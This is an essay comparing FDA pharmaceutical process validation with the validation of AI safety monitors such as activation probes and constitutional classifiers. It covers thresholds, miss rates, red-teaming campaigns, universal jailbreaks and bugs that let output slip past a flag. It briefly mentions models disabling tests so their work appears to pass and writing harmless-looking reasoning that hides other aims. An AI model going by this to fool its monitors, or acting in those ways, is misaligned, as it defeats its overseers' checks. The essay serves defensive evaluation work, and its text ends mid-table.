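# Can pharmaceutical process validation be used to validate safety monitors on frontier AI models?

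## What is pharmaceutical process validation, and which AI monitors might it apply to?

In process validation, drug makers collect and evaluate data, from design through routine production, to show that a manufacturing process consistently delivers what it should. United States law requires it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects for it. A medicine is legally adulterated if its maker's methods fall short of good manufacturing practice, even if no one has found a fault in the medicine itself.

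Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have a similar problem. They run safety monitors, automated systems that watch a model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions for harm, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Monitors make mistakes, so a company that relies on one needs evidence that it works and will keep working. Drug makers and their regulators have argued for decades over how much evidence is enough for a manufacturing process. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to apply their whole method to safety monitors.

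### Why drug makers do more than test the product

Before 1963, according to the trade magazine PharmTech, the FDA could prove that a process had failed only by analysing samples of the finished drug and showing that they departed from the specification. But a test of a sample is direct evidence about that sample only. Some tests also destroy what they measure, so a company can't use them on every unit it plans to sell. The Global Harmonization Task Force, which wrote guidance for makers of medical devices, called validation vitally important where only destructive testing could show that a product met its requirements (GHTF, 2004).

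Sterility is the standard example. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) quotes a statement from the US compendium of drug standards that no sampling plan can show with complete assurance that the untested units in a sterilised load are sterile. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 vials, all 20 will test clean about 98% of the time.

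Inspectors miss other defects because they look for the wrong thing. The FDA described an infant warmer that failed because of a bad weld that a visual inspection had missed. It also described a recall of insulin syringes that had looked clean. Silicone oil left over from manufacturing was clogging the needles, and the problem appeared only when the syringes were used.

The FDA concluded from cases like these that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". The manufacturer has to build it in by controlling each step. The FDA still expected product tests to play a major role in nearly every case, but it did not consider them sufficient on their own.

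### From three batches to three stages

In its 1987 guideline, the agency asked manufacturers to write a protocol, run the process under realistic conditions (including the worst that normal operation allows) and repeat the runs a "sufficient number" of times to show the results were reproducible. It did not specify how many runs were sufficient, though the number three appears in a footnote quoting a 1981 industry guideline on sterilising medical devices with ethylene oxide gas.

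Three batches nevertheless became the customary minimum. In 1993 a federal court, in a case between the government and the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories, described validation of a new product as requiring at least three consecutive batches. In 1994 the FDA told its inspectors, in *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues*, that demonstrating consistency took at least three. Officials have since disagreed slightly about whose idea it was. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Do I hear three?* quotes an FDA district director, Doug Ellsworth, as saying that "the Barr decision produced the three batches" and that everyone now denied having said it. The FDA now says in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that neither the regulations nor its policy specifies a minimum, but concedes that wording in its past guidance helped the idea spread.

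The three-batch rule gave weak assurance about later batches. A process that spoils one batch in five would be unacceptable to patients and regulators, but if the batches are independent, it will still produce three good ones in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Real validation batches are probably less informative than independent ones, because a company tends to make them close together, with similar raw materials and staff who are taking extra care. Later production brings new suppliers, new staff and new machines. The FDA had warned in 1987 that if a firm switches to a different type of blender but keeps the old mixing times, its tablets can vary in potency, so three good batches from the old blender are not evidence that the new one works.

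In January 2011 the agency replaced the guideline. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) treats validation as something that lasts as long as the product does, and divides it into three stages:

1. Process design. The manufacturer uses laboratory and pilot-scale work to decide how it will make the drug. It studies what causes the output to vary, and sets controls to match the risk.
2. Process qualification. The manufacturer tests the finished design under real operating conditions, with the actual equipment and the staff who will normally run it, against criteria that it wrote down beforehand. Except in special situations such as a drug shortage, it may not sell the drug until the process has passed.
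3. Continued process verification. Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting and analysing production data to check that the process stays in control. What it finds may send it back to more design work or more qualification.

A quality attribute is a measurable property that the output must have, such as a tablet's weight, hardness, potency or how readily it dissolves. A process is in a state of control, which the FDA also calls "the validated state", when its controls give continuing assurance of performance and quality. Treating validation as a state that a process can fall out of is perhaps the largest departure from the three-batch habit, in which a company validated a process once and filed the report. Under the new guidance, the manufacturer has to keep the process in that state as materials, equipment and people change.

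Adoption of the change has been uneven. *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a retrospective from the pharmaceutical engineers' society ISPE, found that many national markets still expect three batches. Some companies whose risk analysis calls for more than three do extra design work so that they can stop at three.

The 2011 guidance excludes medical devices and does not specifically discuss how to validate the software that controls automated equipment. It does not cover AI monitors either, so applying it to one means borrowing its reasoning.

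### The monitors around a frontier model

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An input check scores the message before the model answers and lets it through. As the model writes its reply, a probe scores each new token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes little compute to run and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce the next token. In most conversations the score stays low, but here the subject is close to poison gas, so the score passes a set limit and the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, itself a language model. The larger classifier reads the question and answer together and finds ordinary safety advice, and the user doesn't notice the check. Later, an offline monitor searches the stored logs for patterns that no single exchange would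 reveal, such as a series of innocent-looking questions from one account that together suggest a harmful purpose.

The example is a composite, but companies have built all of its parts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that check users' prompts for cyberattack requests. That work informed the probes now running in Google's public Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that ran a probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. This was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on live traffic and its operators record its decisions without acting on them. In December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of the live traffic.

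Companies use this arrangement to save computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion. A company can therefore run the probe on everything, but the classifier only on what looks suspicious.

The larger model in Anthropic's system is a constitutional classifier. A safety classifier is any monitor that labels an exchange as allowed or harmful and can block it, and a constitutional classifier is one trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the technique, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a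 model without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time against the same model with them. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. An attacker who has one can ask a series of questions without finding a new jailbreak for each.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists other kinds of monitor: general language models prompted to act as classifiers, fixed-rule tools that scan generated code for insecure patterns, and human reviewers who look at what the automated systems flag.

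All the monitors in the cleaning-products example guard against misuse by the user. An oversight model is an AI model that watches another AI model for that model's own misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent with no malicious user behind it might disable a test so that its work appears to pass. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the same detection methods can serve both purposes, and a monitor of the AI itself can also draw on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The Forum acknowledges, however, that a more sophisticated model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while it conceals something else. Unlike a tablet, a user who wants forbidden help has a stake in passing inspection, and a model watched by an oversight model might have one too.

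### Threshold, miss rate and false positive rate

Most of these monitors give each exchange a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The table uses invented counts for one monitor at two thresholds, on traffic with 200 harmful and 100,000 harmless exchanges.

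| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 190 | 160 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmless, passed | 99,000 | 99,950 |
| Miss rate | 10 / 200 = 5% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% | 50 / 100,000 = 0.05% |

Raising the threshold avoids flagging 950 innocent users but misses 30 more harmful exchanges. Only the threshold has changed, so a miss rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. At the lower threshold, only 190 of the 1,190 flags, about one in six, are correct. Few companies would accept this if every flag led to a refusal. A two-step system eases the problem because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds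 for their probe. Their system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and consults a larger model only when the score falls in between. With the larger model handling about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, although the error bars were wide.

Published error rates for AI monitors have to be compared carefully because they can be measured in different ways. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless records in a validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in separate test data, while a language model that read only the text caught 72.7%. The 5% can't be compared directly with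 Anthropic's 0.05%, because Reflection AI used harmless records that it had chosen to be difficult, while Anthropic counted flags on ordinary traffic. It also can't be compared directly with the probe's 6.9% miss rate, which is a share of passages rather than whole records.

In pharmaceutical terms, the miss rate and the false positive rate are natural candidates for a monitor's quality attributes, but the miss rate is harder to measure. The number of harmful exchanges in the table is invented, and nobody knows the real number in live traffic. Anthropic could count what its system flagged in December 2025, and reviewers could in principle check each flag, but a harmful exchange that the system missed looks the same in the records as a harmless one. To estimate misses, developers use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguard, and they have to hope that the attacks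 they collect resemble future ones. The laboratory with its 20 clean vials has a similar problem, but attackers, unlike bacteria, can read about the test and change their approach.

Evidence that a monitor works also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model they monitor, and frontier developers now release new versions within weeks of each other. A drug maker that changed its main ingredient that often would spend almost all its time in the qualification stage. This leaves open what it would take to validate such a monitor and how long the validation would hold.

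## What must be specified before a monitor is tested?

In process design, the first stage of validation, a drug maker looks for anything that could make one batch differ from the next. The FDA lists some likely causes in its 2011 guidance: different lots of an ingredient, different operators, changes in the environment, and the measuring equipment itself. The maker then runs designed experiments, in which it changes several inputs according to a plan and records how the outputs respond. This plan includes several inputs because they can interact. A longer mixing time might help a coarse powder but spoil a fine one, and a maker that tested only one powder wouldn't find out. The maker uses the results to set limits for its ingredients and equipment. These limits and the checks that enforce them form a control strategy, which the maker takes into the formal tests of stage 2.

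The FDA does not hold most of this early work to the standards of commercial production, but it expects a company to record which variables it studied and why it judged some of them important. It doesn't generally expect a company to push the process until it fails. That would be a poor standard for AI monitors, because a developer that has never seen its monitor fail has probably not attacked it hard enough.

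### What counts as the process, and what as the product

No agreed mapping exists between the parts of a drug process and the parts of a safety monitor. The one below seems workable, though every row is an imperfect match in some respect.

| Term | In drug manufacturing | In a safety monitor | Where the match is strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Mixing, pressing, coating | Written rules, training data, classifier, threshold and serving system | Developers retrain the classifier often |
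| Product | A tablet | A decision on each exchange | Wrong decisions differ greatly in the harm they do |
| Quality attributes | Potency, purity | Miss rate, false positive rate, delay, cost | Nobody can observe the miss rate on live traffic |
| Adjustable parameters | Mixing time, temperature | Threshold, smoothing window, share of traffic sent for a second check | Some can change only through retraining |
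| Raw material | Powders, solvents | User traffic | Users choose it, and some choose it to defeat the process |

The monitor's decisions are a better choice of product than the classifier the developer builds. The statistics of process validation concern many units made in the same way, and a monitor makes millions of decisions, while a developer usually runs only one version of the classifier at a time. Training could also reasonably be treated as a manufacturing process, with classifiers as its products. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 30 to 40 minutes as the time needed to create a new classifier in response to a new attack, so one recipe could yield a long series of them. But whether the next harmful exchange gets through matters more to the public, and that depends on the monitor's decisions.

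The serving system is the software that passes text to the classifier and acts on the result. It belongs in the process because a fault there can make a good classifier ineffective. Sharma and colleagues, who introduced constitutional classifiers in 2025, received a red-teamer's report of what looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the text, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the whole system end to end.

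A monitor's product is a decision that takes effect at once, whereas a drug maker can hold a batch until the laboratory results come back. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to get serious help with a weapon. One missed exchange may therefore do little damage, but fifty misses for the same person could do a great deal. A miss rate doesn't show whether the misses involved one person or many, so a specification probably needs a separate requirement for universal jailbreaks.

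A monitor's cost belongs in the specification because it determines which monitors a company can afford to run on everything. Cost fits less well among the quality attributes than delay does. Users experience delay, but cost is no more a property of the monitor's decision than a tablet press's electricity bill is a property of the tablet.

Measuring a monitor's miss rate is fairly similar to testing whether a drug-making process removes viruses. When makers can't readily measure an attribute in the product, such as viral clearance, the FDA asks for tighter operating limits and closer monitoring of the process. Makers of biological drugs commonly add a known amount of virus to a small copy of the process and measure how much survives. Red-team attacks correspond to the added virus. The FDA does not treat most viral clearance studies as early design experiments, even though they take place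 in small laboratories. It wants a company's quality unit to oversee them because they support estimates about the real product. Miss rates measured on red-team attacks support the same kind of estimate, so they should have the same oversight.

The comparison with drug manufacturing is weakest for user traffic, the monitor's input. A drug maker writes a specification for each ingredient, tests deliveries and sends back bad lots. The FDA says a company can reduce variation in its inputs, adjust the process to compensate, or do both. A monitor's operator can do little to reduce variation in traffic. It can vet some customers or close accounts, but it can't turn away harmful exchanges before they reach the monitor, because identifying them is the monitor's job.

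The FDA accepts that manufacturers don't generally know the full range of input variation at the design stage. Drug ingredients don't adapt to the manufacturing process, but some users adapt their prompts to the monitor, so a limit that a developer justified with last month's traffic may not hold next month. The developer does control the guarded model's replies, at least until it releases a new model.

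### From written rules to a trained classifier

A constitutional classifier starts as a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues list harmful categories such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones such as explaining the properties of household chemicals. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one because without it the classifier tends to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

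The developers then give the rules to a language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It writes questions across all the categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by rewriting them in known styles of jailbreak. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add harmless material and train a language model on all of it, with one version to judge prompts and another to judge replies as they appear. The second version estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, so that the system can stop the reply partway through.

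Each of these steps is a possible source of variation, and Sharma and colleagues tested some of them. They trained classifiers of five sizes, with different amounts of data and different numbers of transformations, and measured how many attacks each caught at a fixed false positive rate. Detection generally improved as each of these three factors increased. Rules and thresholds had an even larger effect on harmless users. An early prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, designed to block chemical weapons content, had a much longer list of harmless categories, recalibrated thresholds and other changes. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

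The team chose those thresholds by first setting limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations. Within those limits, they picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks and accepted whatever miss rate resulted. A drug manufacturer doing the same would fix how many good tablets the factory may throw away and then accept the resulting level of contamination. The team's method was sensible for comparing designs, but it doesn't establish how many misses would be too many.

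### Ablations as designed experiments

Machine-learning researchers run ablations, in which they remove or alter one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes. The ablations that Cunningham and colleagues published for the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ come close to what the FDA means by designed experiments.

The earlier design used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. This was a weakness because some attacks looked harmless in each half and were recognisable only from the two together. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the light of the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the newer version. This and other efficiency improvements cut compute to 28% of the earlier pair's. Replacing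 the small classifier with a probe cut it to 3.5%.

The probe multiplies the model's activations at each token by learned weights and adds up the results. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and a higher logit means harm is more likely. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two features of the training address this mismatch.

- Logit smoothing averages the score over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8, which on its own would mean near-certain harm, and the 15 before it score −4. The average is −3.25, or about a 4% probability of harm, and the stray token does not set off a block.
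- The softmax-weighted loss decides which tokens matter most when the probe learns from its errors. With the setting that the team used, each token's weight is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.6%, 5% and 95%.

The weighting helps because a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. With the weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

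Cunningham and colleagues used a two-by-two factorial design, training probes with neither feature, with each one alone and with both. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each feature alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and the two together reduced it most.

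The team also varied the smoothing window. Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows. A drug maker would use a result like this to justify an operating range. Probes that read all the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve performance further, unlike in the earlier experiments with full classifiers.

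In the last experiment, which combined monitors, the probe and a separate classifier together outperformed two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. In the production system, the final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the classifier's logit.

This is good process design because it relates inputs to outputs and gives reasons for settings that would otherwise look arbitrary. It is weaker as evidence that the finished monitor meets a standard. When comparing combinations, the researchers chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success on the same test data they used to report it. That probably made little difference here, since equal weights did almost as well, but a drug maker would confirm a setting on fresh batches. The attacks were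 also a fixed collection, and none had been aimed at the new probe.

A specification also has to name the people whose false positives it counts. All the probes and classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a limit on refusals in ordinary conversation doesn't protect biologists from false positives. Refusal rates can also differ between the laboratory and live traffic. The team set both the earlier pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The FDA asks manufacturers to understand how far a small-scale model represents the commercial process, and here the same calibration gave production rates that differed by a factor of almost two.

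### "Significant obstacles" as a standard

A developer can use designed experiments to learn how to lower the miss rate, but not to determine how low it has to be. Anthropic faced this question in May 2025, when it reported on the safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of protection. Its policy required measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

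Anthropic wrote that a quantitative target was difficult to identify because no solid real-world statistics connect AI assistance with such weapons. It instead adopted a largely qualitative standard, under which it would identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings of its policy as disproportionate, including one that would have required safeguards to be 100% effective against the threats it had identified.

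This can't serve as an acceptance criterion as it stands. Given the same results, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the obstacles were significant, and no result would require either of them to fail the monitor.

However, Anthropic has a serious reason for avoiding a number. A limit on a drug impurity can be based on toxicology, which relates dose to harm, but nobody has a similar way to relate a monitor's miss rate to the chance of a catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues made a rough start with a model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If a project needed detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer the model only as an illustration, and its assumption of independence would fail for an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

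But a company can set a limit without knowing the curve. US manufacturing regulations, as the FDA explains them, require manufacturers to base their limits for material still in production on the average and variability of earlier acceptable production, where possible. Anthropic could have set a limit in a similar way. Its report says that on a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming scored 93.1%, and the candidate for release scored 98.3%. Anthropic could have required in advance that any new system score at least as high as the earlier one. It would have needed a fair set of attacks, though. Red-teamers had developed these against an early version of the classifiers, so the comparison may overstate the newer system's advantage.

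Other percentages in the report could not have been pass marks. The candidate blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge, but Anthropic did not want it to block every question, because the set leaves out the most hazardous material.

Anthropic also predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is close to a usable limit, because it has a unit and later events could contradict it. But it's a forecast about months of operation, so a test before release could not confirm it, and it covers only jailbreaks that become public. Under its policy, Anthropic also had to "prespecify empirical evidence" that the system was operating within the accepted risk range. For this, the published report lists things to watch, such as new public jailbreaks and black markets for them, but sets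 no numerical limits.

### Fable 5's categories and safety margin

By 2026 the specifications had become more concrete. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity and biology skills, with classifiers covering both subjects. When a classifier was triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic could tolerate more false positives because each one gave the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

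After a suspension of the model that month, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to legitimate users |
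| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". With this margin, a classifier that slightly misjudges a dangerous request will still tend to block it, and a user with a minor jailbreak may reach only the probably harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users.

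Drug makers use a similar margin. If the law allows a tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, a careful company might reject anything outside 97% to 103%, in case its measurements are slightly off. The company can calculate how wide this margin should be from the known error of its instruments. Anthropic illustrates its margin with a diagram but doesn't give a width, so an outsider can't check whether it is wide enough.

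The categories are more useful for testing, because a developer can collect examples of each and count the classifier's decisions. Anthropic has begun to do this. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, reports the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged across the prohibited and high-risk categories, and the share of defensive work that they blocked. The results on harmful examples reached the maximum score. That is reassuring about plain requests, but a test that a monitor passes completely can't show whether the next version is better or worse. The system card also covers searches for software flaws, but it uses traffic that Anthropic's own monitoring probes had picked up, so the sample could not have included harmful traffic that the probes missed.

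Acceptance criteria would be easiest to set for prohibited use and benign use, where the correct decision is clear. They would be a maximum miss rate for prohibited use and a maximum false positive rate for benign use. Low-risk dual use is harder because Anthropic intends to allow some of these requests and block others, so no individual decision is clearly an error.

A criterion for high-risk dual use would need a date and a fixed list of examples, because the category's boundary moves. The category includes finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so a request can leave it when a competitor releases a better model, even if the request and the classifier stay the same. By contrast, a drug's purity limit doesn't depend on what other companies sell. Anthropic also moved a boundary between versions. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders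 usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to use.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised the biology classifier that summer. The company rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic also verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate before or after the revision, which left a gap in the specification. A drug maker that threw away 85% fewer batches would have to show, with figures, that contamination had not risen.

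A usable criterion might set the following limits, with numbers invented for illustration. The monitor must miss no more than 1% of a fixed set of prohibited-use exchanges, including disguised ones, that the classifier's developers have not seen. At the same threshold, it must block no more than 0.1% of ordinary traffic and no more than 5% of benign security work, and it must add no more than half a second to a reply. No tester may find a universal jailbreak within an agreed number of hours. Anthropic's categories supply most of the definitions such a criterion needs, but the company would still have to choose the limits and commit to them before seeing the results.

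## How would a monitor be qualified before release?

Once a developer has committed to limits, it needs a test that could show its monitor breaking them. Drug makers run an equivalent test in process qualification, the second stage of validation, which the FDA divides into two steps. A company first shows that its building, equipment and utilities (such as purified water) are fit for their purpose. In the second step, which the FDA calls process performance qualification, the company combines them with the real ingredients and the staff who will run the process, and makes full-sized batches.

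### Stage 2 in a drug factory

Suppose a company buys a new tablet press. Its engineers check that the installers connected it as designed and calibrated its sensors. They then run it at every speed and pressure production will need, under a realistic load, with stoppages and restarts. The test lasts as long as a real production run, because a press that holds its pressure for ten minutes may drift after six hours.

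The company then writes a protocol for the full test, which covers:

- the operating conditions and ingredients
- the data that staff will collect, and how they will analyse it
- the tests and acceptance criteria for each significant step
- a sampling plan, with the number of samples and the points at which staff will take them
- the treatment of results that depart from expectations

Staff take more samples than in routine production, enough to support a statistical conclusion about variation within and between batches. The company can require higher statistical confidence for attributes that carry more risk. It also has to record whether it has validated its measuring methods, since a faulty assay could pass a bad batch.

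The relevant departments and the quality unit, which has the authority to reject a batch, should approve the protocol before the test starts. A company that chose its criteria after seeing the results could nearly always find some that the results met. The staff who will do the job every day then run the process under normal conditions, because the scientists who designed it could probably produce a good batch even if those staff couldn't.

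Any departure from the protocol needs approval first, and the company should not exclude a result without a documented scientific reason. The final report covers every deviation and unexpected observation, and ends by stating clearly whether the process met the protocol's conditions and is in a state of control. If it falls short on either, the company must record what remains to be done.

### Releasing a batch before the tests are finished

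The FDA allows one exception, called concurrent release, which it expects companies to use rarely. The company sells a batch made during qualification before completing the whole protocol. This can make sense for a drug made only occasionally, such as a treatment for a rare disease, or for a radioactive drug that decays too quickly for the company to wait. It can also make sense for a medically necessary drug in short supply, if the company coordinates with the agency.

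The company still has to explain its reasons in the protocol, and each batch must meet its own release criteria. In a shortage, the FDA expects expanded testing of every batch. The company also has to follow the batch after sale, assess complaints quickly and take corrective action if later results are bad. According to the practitioner's blog post *The Annex 15 Revision Is Coming*, a proposed revision of the European Union's validation rules would tighten expectations for concurrent validation.

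An AI developer could make a reasonable case for concurrent release when it has a fix for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. Anthropic estimated in its ASL-3 report that evaluating a newly trained classifier takes one to two hours, which is too short to include weeks of red-teaming. Waiting for the red-teaming would let attackers keep using the jailbreak. The developer could release the fix after the short evaluation, have people review more of the classifier's decisions than usual, and complete the red-teaming afterwards.

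The case for releasing a new model this way is weaker, because a launch is seldom as urgent as a drug shortage. An AI developer also can't recall a dangerous answer the way a drug maker can recall tablets that patients haven't taken yet.

### A protocol for a classifier

The table outlines a qualification protocol for a safety classifier. The numbers are invented, and a real protocol would have to justify its own.

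| Part of the protocol | What the developer would fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact classifier, written rules, threshold and serving software, and the model they guard |
| Equipment | Production servers at peak load, with restarts and a deliberate failure of the classifier |
| Ordinary traffic | 30 days of shadow deployment on every product that will use the classifier |
| Fixed test sets | The name, size and date of each set, and a list of who has seen it |
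| Red-teaming | 2,000 hours by at least 50 people, some with automated tools, on questions new to the classifier's developers |
| Measurement | The scoring method, and how often it disagrees with experts |
| Pass criteria | Limits on misses, false positives and delay, and no universal jailbreak |
| Failures | The results that end the test, and the parts that the developer must repeat after a fix |
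| Approval | Signatures from people who did not build the classifier |

Qualification includes a deliberate failure because a classifier can stop working while the model keeps answering. A tester can switch the classifier off and see whether the model returns an error or keeps answering unguarded. Anthropic wrote that it would treat a period of unguarded operation as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak is available.

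Developers would probably find the rule on failures the hardest to keep. Suppose a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after 1,200 of the 2,000 hours. The developer retrains the classifier, the attack stops working, and the testers spend the remaining 800 hours without finding another. Reporting this as 2,000 hours of red-teaming with one vulnerability, now fixed, would be misleading, because the old classifier failed after 1,200 hours and the new one has been tested for only 800. A strict protocol would restart the count of hours from zero when the classifier was retrained.

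If the developer changes the classifier during the test, it learns the strength of neither the original nor the new version. A developer might object that freezing the classifier is unrealistic, since in normal operation it would fix weaknesses as they appeared. That is a fair point about the company's defences as a whole, but the speed of repair is a separate property, which the developer can measure by timing how long a fix takes to reach users.

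The sampling plan should also include questions of varying difficulty, because some are much easier to jailbreak than others. In the first large test of constitutional classifiers, only four reports contained successful jailbreaks for the most resistant question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A developer that tested only resistant questions would overestimate how well its monitor works, just as a factory could overestimate a batch's quality by taking every sample from the middle.

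### The red-teaming of early 2025

That first test came close to parts of such a protocol. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody succeeded, despite spending more than 3,000 hours by the company's estimate. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a system too restrictive for any company to release.

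Anthropic then opened a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with a more practical version of the classifiers and eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Of the 339 participants who passed the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of these four participants' jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its finder had to feed in parts of one answer. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

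Anthropic set a good example by leaving the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, so all the results applied to the same system. The system would have failed if the pass criterion had been "no universal jailbreak", but Anthropic ran the challenge as a stress test, to gather data and improve the classifiers before putting them into production.

The company changed the incentives partway through, announcing prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on 5 February, two days after the start. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and all four successes came in the last two. The first five days are an imperfect measure of the classifiers' strength, because the company had not yet offered any money for two of them. A drug maker would have to record a change like this as a deviation and discuss its effect.

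The challenge also showed that results depend heavily on the measuring instrument, here a language model that compared each answer with an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic later found that this grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Only four people passed, so even one wrong grade could matter. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

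A more awkward problem is that a pass meant something different for each question in Anthropic's ASL-3 report. The grader gave a point for each important detail, and each question had a passing score. The passing score was 4 on both the second and sixth questions, but the unguarded model averaged 4.4 on the second and 9.6 on the sixth. An attacker therefore needed about 91% of the unguarded model's average score to pass the second question, but only about 42% to pass the sixth. Anthropic wrote that the unguarded model scored consistently much higher than the successful jailbreaks, but on the second question the jailbreaks averaged 4.8, slightly more than the unguarded model. A protocol that specified the grader's accuracy and a common passing level would have exposed the differences between questions before the test.

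### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues later red-teamed four generations of the system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The compute figures are percentages of the oldest system's compute.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused or flagged | Compute |
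|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
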